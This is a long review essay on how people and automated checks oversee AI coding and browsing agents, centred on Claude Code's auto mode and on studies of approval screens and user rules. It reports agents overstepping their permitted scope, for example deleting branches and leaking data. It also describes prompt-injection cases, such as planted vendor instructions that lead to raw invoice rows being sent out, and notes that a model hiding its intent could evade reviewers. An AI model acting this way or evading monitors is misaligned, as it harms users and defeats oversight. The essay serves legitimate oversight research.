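Anthropic's second comparison uses data from ordinary use, which avoids some of the objections to an artificial task. Its researchers took sessions from May and June 2026 that an internal safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

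Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

These users chose their own mode, and developers who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where any mistake scores higher. Auto mode's percentage would also be artificially low if a blocked attempt was enough to get a session flagged, because its total would then include many sessions in which no harm occurred. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of serious harm in everyday use.

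Some of the harm in manual mode may also have come from commands that never produced a prompt, because many people had written broad "allow" rules. Auto mode suspends those rules, so part of its advantage could come from reviewing actions that nobody had been reviewing. That would still favour making auto mode the default, but it would make the gap weaker evidence that the check judges better than people.

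### Tests by outside groups

Anthropic commissioned the tester study and sells the product that did better in it, so outside evidence is especially important. In a blog post with the same title as the company's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions.

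The company had already paid for two outside evaluations. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set Apollo had withheld. In the other evaluation, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

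The second result is impressive for the product as a whole, but it shows little about how well the check works. With Claude Code's permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so there were almost none left for the check to stop.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation. The researchers wrote 128 requests for software maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. For example, a request might not specify which of several old branches of a project the agent could delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and they classified each as authorised or not.

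The check failed to stop 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Machine Heart's summary of the research, reports that it missed 115 and caught 27. More than a third of all the actions were of a kind that auto mode does not send for review. Even among the 160 it did review, the check missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones (by calculation, 64 of 91) and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones (22 of 69).

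Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their tasks ambiguous. Anthropic has also changed the check since April. But people often give vague instructions, so the result is hard to dismiss as an artificial extreme. It also matches Anthropic's own finding that the check tended to mistake a loosely related request for consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the first trial version, had warned that the check might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

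No users took the same test as the check, so the results can't show that a user would have done better. The check stopped 19% of the unauthorised actions in Ji's tasks and the paid testers refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, but the two sets of commands are too different for a direct comparison. In an ambiguous case, a user has the advantage of knowing what they meant. A prompt such as "Did you mean these four branches?" would use that knowledge, provided the user read the prompt.

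A second independent test had less severe results, but it tested auto mode less directly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran 682 programming tasks in which the obvious way of doing the job would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. The agent completed 44.0% of tasks safely with auto mode and 57.4% with no approval step. Neither the agent nor the checking model was one of Anthropic's, and the runs without approval used different software to operate the agent. The results therefore concern auto mode's rules and structure more than the product people use.

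Wu and colleagues also built their own check, which runs each command in an isolated environment, examines what changed, and restores the earlier state if the command is blocked. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in check with it, the rate of harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. This result is encouraging for supporters of automated checks, because developers can give software better evidence about every command, whereas a person would have to read that evidence hundreds of times a day.

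### Which decisions stay with the user

Anthropic doesn't recommend leaving everything to auto mode. In March it called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its documentation, it also warns users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. Users can follow this advice by writing "ask" rules, such as one that requires approval before any code leaves the computer.

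OpenAI's researchers are similarly cautious about their own automated reviewer. It caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues write that it does not guarantee security. They add that it does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model might make a harmful request look harmless or do damage without asking for approval.

The tester study gives reason to doubt the advice to review important changes by hand, since people caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. They might do better if they saw far fewer prompts, each about something serious, but Anthropic's study did not include that condition. The testers did perform better early in a session, which gives the idea some support, but even that rate, 17%, is low. A user who knows that a check is running might also assume that nothing is wrong when it raises no warning.

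An experiment with less technical users produced much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and file handling. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third wrote rules in advance for broad kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

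The published counts and differences imply that people who judged each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, and that the automated review blocked about 54%. Given the study's margins of error, that gap is too small to show that either did better. But 60% is much higher than the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw descriptions of everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. Yan's participants also answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were wrong, so they had reason to stay alert. Any of these differences could account for the higher rate.

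The group that wrote rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreaching actions. Its members could have decided in advance with "allow" or "never", but for 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which sent the decision back to them when the agent acted. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group.

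## The view that better interfaces would let users catch more

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by asking people for approval less often. Many researchers in human-computer interaction think people approve bad actions largely because the interface doesn't show them when their judgement is needed, or gives them too little information to judge by.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. Even a user who reads the prompt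 carefully has no reason to refuse, because the fault lies in an earlier step that the prompt does not show.

The view also depends on the claim that only users know what they wanted, so software cannot take over every decision. The ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code are an example.

If this view is right, better interfaces should raise the share of bad actions that users catch. They might also reduce the number of bad actions that occur, which would be just as welcome but wouldn't show that users had become better at noticing them.

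### Four oversight strategies on the live web

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, measured the two effects separately. They studied 48 people supervising agents in a live web environment under four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was engaged while the agent carried it out. Earlier studies had mostly tested single features of an interface, which made it hard to compare whole strategies.

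The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often users faced a problematic action than whether they could correct a visible one. Agents took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but users of those strategies did not have an equally strong advantage in stopping such actions once they appeared.

If every problem becomes visible, the share of tasks that end with an uncorrected problem is

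P(uncorrected) = P(problem occurs) × (1 − P(user corrects it))

Suppose a problem occurs in 20% of tasks and users correct half of these problems, so 10% of tasks end badly. A planning step that halves the number of problems would reduce this to 5%, as would a display that raises the correction rate from 50% to 75%. But the planning step would not make users better at noticing problems, and it would give them no extra protection when the agent departs from the plan.

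In Chen and colleagues' interviews, whether people intervened depended partly on their controls, but also on whether a risky moment looked like one that called for a decision, which may explain the difference. With a plan, users can rule out a bad route before the agent starts. Once the agent is running, a click that shares the user's location may look much like a click that closes a cookie notice, and a stop button helps only if the user sees a reason to press it. Claude Code users similarly push back on plans far more often than on individual permission requests.

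The weak result for correction is less certain than the result for exposure. People can correct a problem only in sessions where one occurs, so the study produced less data on correction, and the least under the strategies that prevented the most problems. With 48 participants, it could have missed a moderate improvement.

### What people see when they watch an agent

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, examined what happens to people's attention while an agent works. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate a website's visitors, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The researchers built a website for each of 16 kinds of dark pattern and first tested six AI agents on their own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided ten of the 16. Sometimes an agent noticed the dark pattern but carried on anyway. In one run, Claude noted that the shopping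 cart contained a duplicate item and then checked out.

OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 traps and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Tang and colleagues therefore used it for the second phase, in which 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. The researchers counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement. They did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

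| Manipulative design | Operator alone | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people watching Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | Stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | Stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | Stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | Stopped to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | Stopped to ask | 40.0% | 25.0% |
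| The other 11 designs (average) | Avoided | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues' results table shows that people did better when watching in ten of the 16 tasks, the same in four and worse in two, although they write that people did better in 14. Average avoidance across all 16 tasks rose from 72% to about 85%.

Some of that rise is due to the agent. If the recordings matched Operator's earlier runs, participants could avoid the 11 traps that Operator avoided just by letting it continue. The five designs where Operator stopped to ask are a better test of the participants, and avoidance on those rose from an average of 33% to 54%. Participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it asked them to confirm.

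But people could also avoid a trap without noticing it. Many ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They faced no penalty for stopping. Every website contained a trap, so the study could not measure how much good work the same caution would have interrupted.

Watching also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design 66% of the time after watching the agent and 59% of the time after working alone. The difference and the sample are both small, but participants' descriptions make the result more believable. Four looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two inspected only the browser tab it had opened. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Someone shopping alone has to look at several products to choose one,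 whereas someone watching an agent can follow its cursor from page to page without comparing anything.

The layout made this worse because Operator's written plan appeared in one panel and its browser in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions as they did so. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The effort participants spent working out what the agent was doing left less for checking whether the page was deceptive.

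Tang and colleagues propose marking the live page to show which sections the agent has read, which options it considered and which suspicious elements it found. They also want agents to hand control to the user when a request is ambiguous, for example by offering three products instead of buying one. They did not test either idea.

### Asking at better-chosen moments

Software can also try to identify when a person is needed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes PlowPilot, a browser extension that asks for input only when a model predicts that the user is likely to intervene. In a preliminary study, users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version built on the same agent, which asked for confirmation and let them intervene at any step. The ratings measure how people felt about working with it, so they don't show whether anyone caught more errors.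 Because the model predicts when people would intervene, the extension may not ask for input when they would fail to recognise that they should.

Yan's comparison of permission methods contains a more direct test. In the group with automated review, the model let eight of the agent's 18 actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The group's 54% blocking rate therefore resulted from the participants' decisions. They approved 142 of the 308 overreaching actions sent to them.

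Participants who had to approve all 18 actions refused about 60% of the overreach. Limiting the prompts to the most important ones therefore did not help, even though seven of every ten prompts now concerned overreach, up from seven of 18. The prompts had the same wording in both groups and did not explain why the model had flagged an action. Prompts that gave the reason might work better.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the automated-review group, 84% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. The task hadn't called for this, but many people would be happy with it. Only 30% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

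### Rules that users write or choose

A user who decides in advance what an agent may do doesn't have to recognise each bad action. In Yan's rule-writing group, the rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. But participants mostly chose "ask", which gave up this advantage.

Reading the user's bank transactions and reading their private messages were both overreach, so a "never" rule on private information would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for this category, then approved 32 of the 46 requests. They could not have known beforehand that "never" would block nothing useful. Across all four categories, "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions and 11 that the task required, all in the other categories.

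One of Yan's exploratory results casts some doubt on the claim that users know what they want. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight sample actions. In 56 cases, participants who had answered "never" were later prompted about the matching overreaching action, and they approved it in 24. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling would not have alerted them to the difference.

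Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later added participants only to the rule-writing group. The main result doesn't depend on these additions, since the original 16 rule-writers still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't clearly save time. Total time, including writing the rules, fell only from 142 seconds to 129, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

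*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and lets users set narrower rules when the agent makes a request. If the agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches of the current file only or of the whole folder. ConLeash records the permission along four dimensions: where the information comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does. Later requests run without a prompt if they stay within the approved limits on all four. If the agent then tries to search the user's entire home directory, the search goes beyond the approved source and ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, which no later approval can override.

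In a study with 16 people, each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. They granted lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual buttons, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. In three further tasks they wrote 48 prohibitions, and the system enforced 45 of them. The other three failed because of vague wording such as "don't touch my photos".

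These participants were much more willing than Yan's to make decisions in advance, probably because they were responding to a specific request and could approve a single folder, while Yan's participants had to decide about all deletions before seeing any. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The 45 enforced prohibitions also came from tasks that required participants to write one, so they show that people can express a limit, which is easier than foreseeing the need for one.

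Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash detected 278 of 291 points at which the agent exceeded an earlier permission, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to count these points, whereas auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. A developer might not mind some of the actions counted, such as an agent editing a second project. When an agent exceeds a permission, ConLeash usually responds with another prompt, so the outcome again depends on how the user responds. The study of 16 people did not measure whether they refused requests that went too far.

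### Whether a better screen improves recognition

Hossain and colleagues did measure refusals. They tested four approval screens that showed different amounts of the evidence, with 20 volunteers per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmless and six malicious requests.

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
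| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen quotes the user's restriction. Text just above the buttons shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The screen highlights the log entries that support this. It does not label the action a violation, so the user still has to judge whether it is one.

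People refused more harmless requests as the screens became fuller, which raises the possibility that they had simply become more suspicious. Signal detection theory offers a way to check, by comparing hits with false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a higher d′ means that someone is better at telling bad requests from good ones. People became more willing to refuse requests, but they also became better at judging them, since d′ calculated from the pooled results rises from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the last screen.

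This is good evidence that people miss some anomalous actions because the screen leaves out information they need. Most of the gain came from adding that information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 with either of the two fullest screens.

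The better judgements also took about twice as long. At these median times, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes with the last screen and 27 with the short description. The volunteers had no other work to do, and half of what they saw was malicious. Someone who gets dozens of routine prompts a day might not read the extra evidence.

Users made all of these decisions before the agent carried out the request. In the invoice example, the agent had already made the mistake of copying the raw rows, and the approval screen gave the user a last chance to stop the data leaving. The experiment shows that people can recognise an earlier fault if the agent pauses and the screen explains it. It doesn't show that they would spot one while the agent was running, when Chen and colleagues found the weaker gains. Many people may not be watching while the agent runs. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight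 of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring optional. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo, but nobody in that experiment used such a countdown.

The software behind Hossain and colleagues' screen can also block actions on its own. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, reported too little evidence on six and missed seven. It also wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. The volunteers judged different cases, and their screens always showed the correct consequence, yet they refused only 76% of the malicious requests and wrongly refused 14% of the harmless ones. When a user has already set a limit that software can check, asking them again may add little. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block clear violations and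 sending people the cases where evidence is missing, with a note on the screen saying what is missing.

That arrangement would make users rely on the software's account of what the agent had done. Hossain and colleagues point to an earlier design for action logs that helped people find errors faster but gave them false confidence. They warn that a confidently worded but wrong statement of an action's consequence could produce the automation bias that their screen is meant to reduce. They call for an experiment that shows people wrong or incomplete summaries to see whether they notice.

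## The view that checking less is often reasonable

Approval screens that show more evidence help people refuse bad requests, but they take about twice as long to read, and nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless. A user who no longer reads every request may therefore be using limited attention well. Researchers made a similar argument about automation long before AI agents existed.

### Missed failures and the ideal monitor

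In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a machine's failure does not prove that a person was complacent. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time. Even an ideal monitor would check an instrument that fails every hour far more often than one that fails once a year, and would sometimes miss a failure between checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the ideal monitor would check, then show that the real person checked less often.

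Moray and Inagaki also objected to blaming the operator. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Definitions of complacency now generally include such a standard, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In practice, researchers have often just counted missed or late detections.

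*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to supply the missing standard. The researchers calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to data from earlier research. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it inefficiently but became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

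This only partly supports the participants' behavior, because they still fell short of the ideal. In this model, the best strategy was also the same at every level of reliability, so the automation's good record did not by itself justify checking less.

### When reading an action is worth the cost

A simple rule applies the same idea to a single action by an AI agent. Reading the action is worthwhile when

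p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the chance that the reader would recognise and stop it, L is the loss averted, and c is the time and effort that reading takes.

Suppose one action in 2,000 is harmful, and a user who reads a harmful action stops it 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands. Suppose also that reading an action takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.50 if the user's time is worth $60 an hour. If stopping a harmful action averts a loss of $1,000, the expected gain from reading each action is about $0.07, which is less than the cost. If it averts a loss of $100,000, the expected gain is $6.80, and reading is worthwhile. The break-even point is a loss of about $7,350.

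These numbers probably understate the value of reading. The testers' detection rate averages people who read the command with people who clicked through, but 30 seconds is the time needed to read carefully. If careful readers caught 60% of harmful actions, reading would be worthwhile when the potential loss was about $1,700 or more.

On the other hand, reading requests may tire users as well as take up their time. The testers' refusal rate fell to about 5% late in long sessions, and at that rate the break-even loss is $20,000. If tiredness caused the fall, each trivial request a user reads makes them slightly less likely to catch an important one. However, the evidence that skipping trivial requests would preserve attention is weak. Yan's participants did no better when software cut their prompts from 18 to 10.

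An automated check changes the calculation much more. Based on Anthropic's tester study, a reader would catch only six more per 1,053 dangerous commands once the check is running, which raises the break-even loss to about $175,000. Six catches is a small sample, but even if the estimate were off by several times, there would be little reason to read routine actions a second time.

The rule also favours reading actions that nobody can undo, because a reversible mistake usually does less harm when it is noticed late. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a user who read only the irreversible actions would read eight in every 1,000, at a cost of $4 instead of $500 for reading them all. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly recommends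 concentrating attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the person who delegated it.

Someone still has to pick out those eight actions. Anthropic's estimate came from an AI model's classification, and a user can't sort actions by reversibility without reading them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also points out that some of the work moves to before and after the agent runs. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, then validate the result and repair any damage afterwards. A user who turns off permission prompts and does none of this saves more time than the rule justifies.

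### From approving actions to watching the agent

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

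Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. On this reading, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

Data from Anthropic's staff fit the idea that people step in less when there is less need. Between August and December, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. But Zhang and colleagues' tests showed that success at a task is weak evidence that an agent stayed within bounds.

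Nor do the interruptions show that users caught harmful actions. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deployment | 7% |
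| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but no category specifically covers that. The list also leaves out about a third of the interruptions. Most of the reasons it gives are ordinary parts of working with an assistant, and a user could interrupt for any of them without having checked any command for danger.

The rise from 5% to 9% has other possible causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users were also unusual, and may have worked differently from the start. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it was published had averaged about five a day.

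Anthropic reports auto-approval and interruptions as separate trends, so it is unclear whether the users who switched to auto-approval were the ones who interrupted the agent more. A better test would be to show users a harmless action that looks dangerous during sessions without manual approval, and count how many stop the agent.

Another of the study's findings fits the view less well. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Some of those complex tasks could clearly do damage, though complexity isn't the same as danger. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In terms of the rule, people may be checking less because reading all the steps takes more effort,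 even where the possible loss has also grown.

Watching works better for some jobs than others. Developers can test software and compare versions before releasing it, so they have a second chance to find a mistake. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Interrupting an agent also doesn't help once it has sent a confidential file, so a user who has stopped approving such actions in advance needs another safeguard.

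### How little users can learn about the risk

Users rarely know p. Someone who reviews 100 actions a day, of which one in 2,000 is harmful, will see a harmful action about once every 20 days. If they recognise 13.6% of these, they will recognise one about every 147 days. They may discover others later from the damage, but they might never discover a defect with no obvious effects.

A long run without trouble is weaker evidence than it seems. A common rule of thumb is that if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. To conclude that p is below one in 2,000, a user would need 6,000 actions without harm, and would have to be sure of noticing any harm that occurred. A user who noticed only 13.6% of harmful actions would need about 44,000 actions with no harm noticed. Even then, the conclusion would hold only for the same agent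 doing the same sort of work, as Summer Yue found when she moved her agent to a larger inbox.

Aerossurance recounts a 2015 near miss on a British railway that shows how quickly people can conclude that skipping a precaution is safe. A team of track workers near Doncaster had walked back from their work site without having the line closed to trains, and nothing had happened. They assumed they could do the same after lunch.

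In a 2012 conference paper that Aerossurance discusses, Gemma Innes-Jones distinguished between failing to perceive a risk and perceiving it correctly but accepting it. The case for checking less applies only to the second. A user who knows roughly how often an agent fails, and lets it rename photos unsupervised, is using attention sensibly. Another user might change the same setting without having considered what could go wrong, and the two would look identical in usage data.

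*When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when a user should confirm the steps of a long task, warns that optimistic messages based on benchmarks can lead people to trust an agent too much and even stop checking it. It also suggests that checking is still worthwhile when errors are rare, though less for catching errors than for keeping the user's trust in line with the agent's performance.

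The rule leaves out that benefit because it includes only the loss that reading one action might prevent. A user could get much of the benefit by reading a random sample. Reading five of 100 daily actions would cost $2.50 instead of $50. The user would miss most harmful actions, but over several months could notice that an agent had begun to overstep regularly.

### Rare disasters and other people's losses

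A user who bases L on typical mistakes can also get the wrong answer. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful actions cost $1,000 and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average loss is then $10,990. With the earlier values of p and q, reading is worth about $0.75 per action, more than the $0.50 it costs, so the user should read every action. If the user instead set L to the typical loss of $1,000, reading would seem worth only $0.07.

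The million-dollar mistake accounts for about 91% of the expected loss in this example, but it occurs once in 200,000 actions. At 100 actions a day, a user would wait more than five years on average to see one. Nearly everyone would conclude from experience that the agent's mistakes cost little.

Even a correct estimate of the average loss can lead people to check too little. A large company may be able to absorb a $1 million loss that could close a small one. This is why people buy insurance even though it costs more than the expected payout. For the same reason, someone whose agent can reach a company's only database might sensibly check the agent's actions more often than the rule recommends.

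The user may also bear only part of the loss. If an agent leaks a customer list, the user might lose $1,000 and the customers $100,000. Reading the request is then worth $0.07 to the user but almost $6.90 to the user and customers combined. A user who considers only their own loss will skip reading it, which is rational for them under the rule.

Firms left to themselves can verify their AI agents' work more than is best for overall welfare, according to an economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). In the model, firms pay for verification, which makes the agents divert less capacity from useful production. Each firm expects a return based on wages staying the same. But if all firms verify more, production and wages rise, so each firm earns less from verification than it expected. If no risk is common to all firms, a small coordinated cut in verification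 would improve overall welfare.

When firms share a risk, there is more reason to check, because each firm's verification also makes losses less likely for the others. In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification improves welfare even when adding verification without cutting capacity would not. The model covers firms' budgets, not people reading prompts, so it can't be used to determine how many actions a user should read. It suggests that running fewer agents and checking them better may be better than keeping the same number and checking more.

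### Low catch rates as a design problem

Under this rule, the lower q is, the less reason users have to read a permission prompt. That makes sense for a user who can't change the product, but the company that designs the prompt partly determines how many bad actions people can recognise in it. If the prompt is incomprehensible, ignoring it may be reasonable, but harmful actions will still get through. Moray and Inagaki made a similar point about blaming operators.

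Evidence suggests that displays keep q low. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who checked a computer-use agent using its existing wordy log missed small but important errors. Hossain and colleagues' best screen raised refusals of malicious requests from 45% to 76%.

The rule can help decide when such a screen is worth the extra time, which was about 17 seconds per request. At $60 an hour, that time costs about $0.28. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, and people still catch harmful requests at the same rates when they are that rare, the slower screen is worth using once the loss from missing one exceeds about $1,800.

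## The view that supervising agents weakens the supervisor

The rule for when to read an action is based on the assumption that a user's ability to recognise a harmful one is fixed or can be improved by a better screen. That ability might also decline as people use agents, because someone who hands over a job stops practising it. Some researchers conclude, in an argument that predates AI agents, that the fault lies in making individual users responsible for catching an agent's mistakes when they lack the skill, time or authority.

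### Bainbridge's argument about industrial operators

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants that run automatically while an operator stands by. Designers who see operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not automate, typically watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner, making adjustments that cause the plant's output to swing around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the fault or the clumsy handling is causing the swings. Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Yet operators take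 over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Operators who take over from an automated system also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information.

Even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then someone has to notice when it fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when a computer is installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can't check those decisions in real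 time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also worried that plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. Developers who learned to program before AI agents existed may be in a similar position today.

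Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to supervising AI agents. Approving a command doesn't require precise timing, and a user can often pause an agent for an hour without much harm, whereas a pilot can't pause an aircraft. The points about supervisors forgetting what they knew and losing track of the current state of the work apply more directly, such as when a developer has to find a fault in code that an agent wrote last month.

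### What extended use does to users

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must judge the agent's steps while pursuing their own goal, and they receive more material than they can read. Mitchell and colleagues argue that relying on the agent gradually weakens the judgement and knowledge users need to supervise it. Their evidence is much stronger for some parts of this argument than for others.

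| Claim | Basis for it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| People use poor shortcuts to judge AI output | Chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests | Shortcuts may not become more common with use |
| Extended use weakens skills and critical thinking | Research on AI and automation in several fields, including early brain recordings of people writing essays | Most of it does not concern people supervising agents |
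| Supervisors lose touch with the work | Developers' accounts of their own experience | Self-reports don't measure how many errors people miss |
| Poor supervision leads to agents that are harder to supervise | Reasoning about how companies train and evaluate agents | Mitchell and colleagues present this only as a potential effect |

In the essay study, people using a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. That may mean they were thinking less about the essay, but it doesn't show that they would later be worse at spotting an agent's error.

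This view also combines several problems. A user may be tired after 50 prompts, may have lost a skill over a year, or may never have learned it. The fall in refusals during the sessions of Anthropic's paid testers fits tiredness, which a break might cure, though it would not restore a lost skill. Supervision itself is also not the obvious cause of skill loss, because someone who delegated the same work and never checked it would get no more practice at it. A direct test would be to plant errors for the same users before and after several months with an agent, and compare them with people who had kept doing some of the work themselves.

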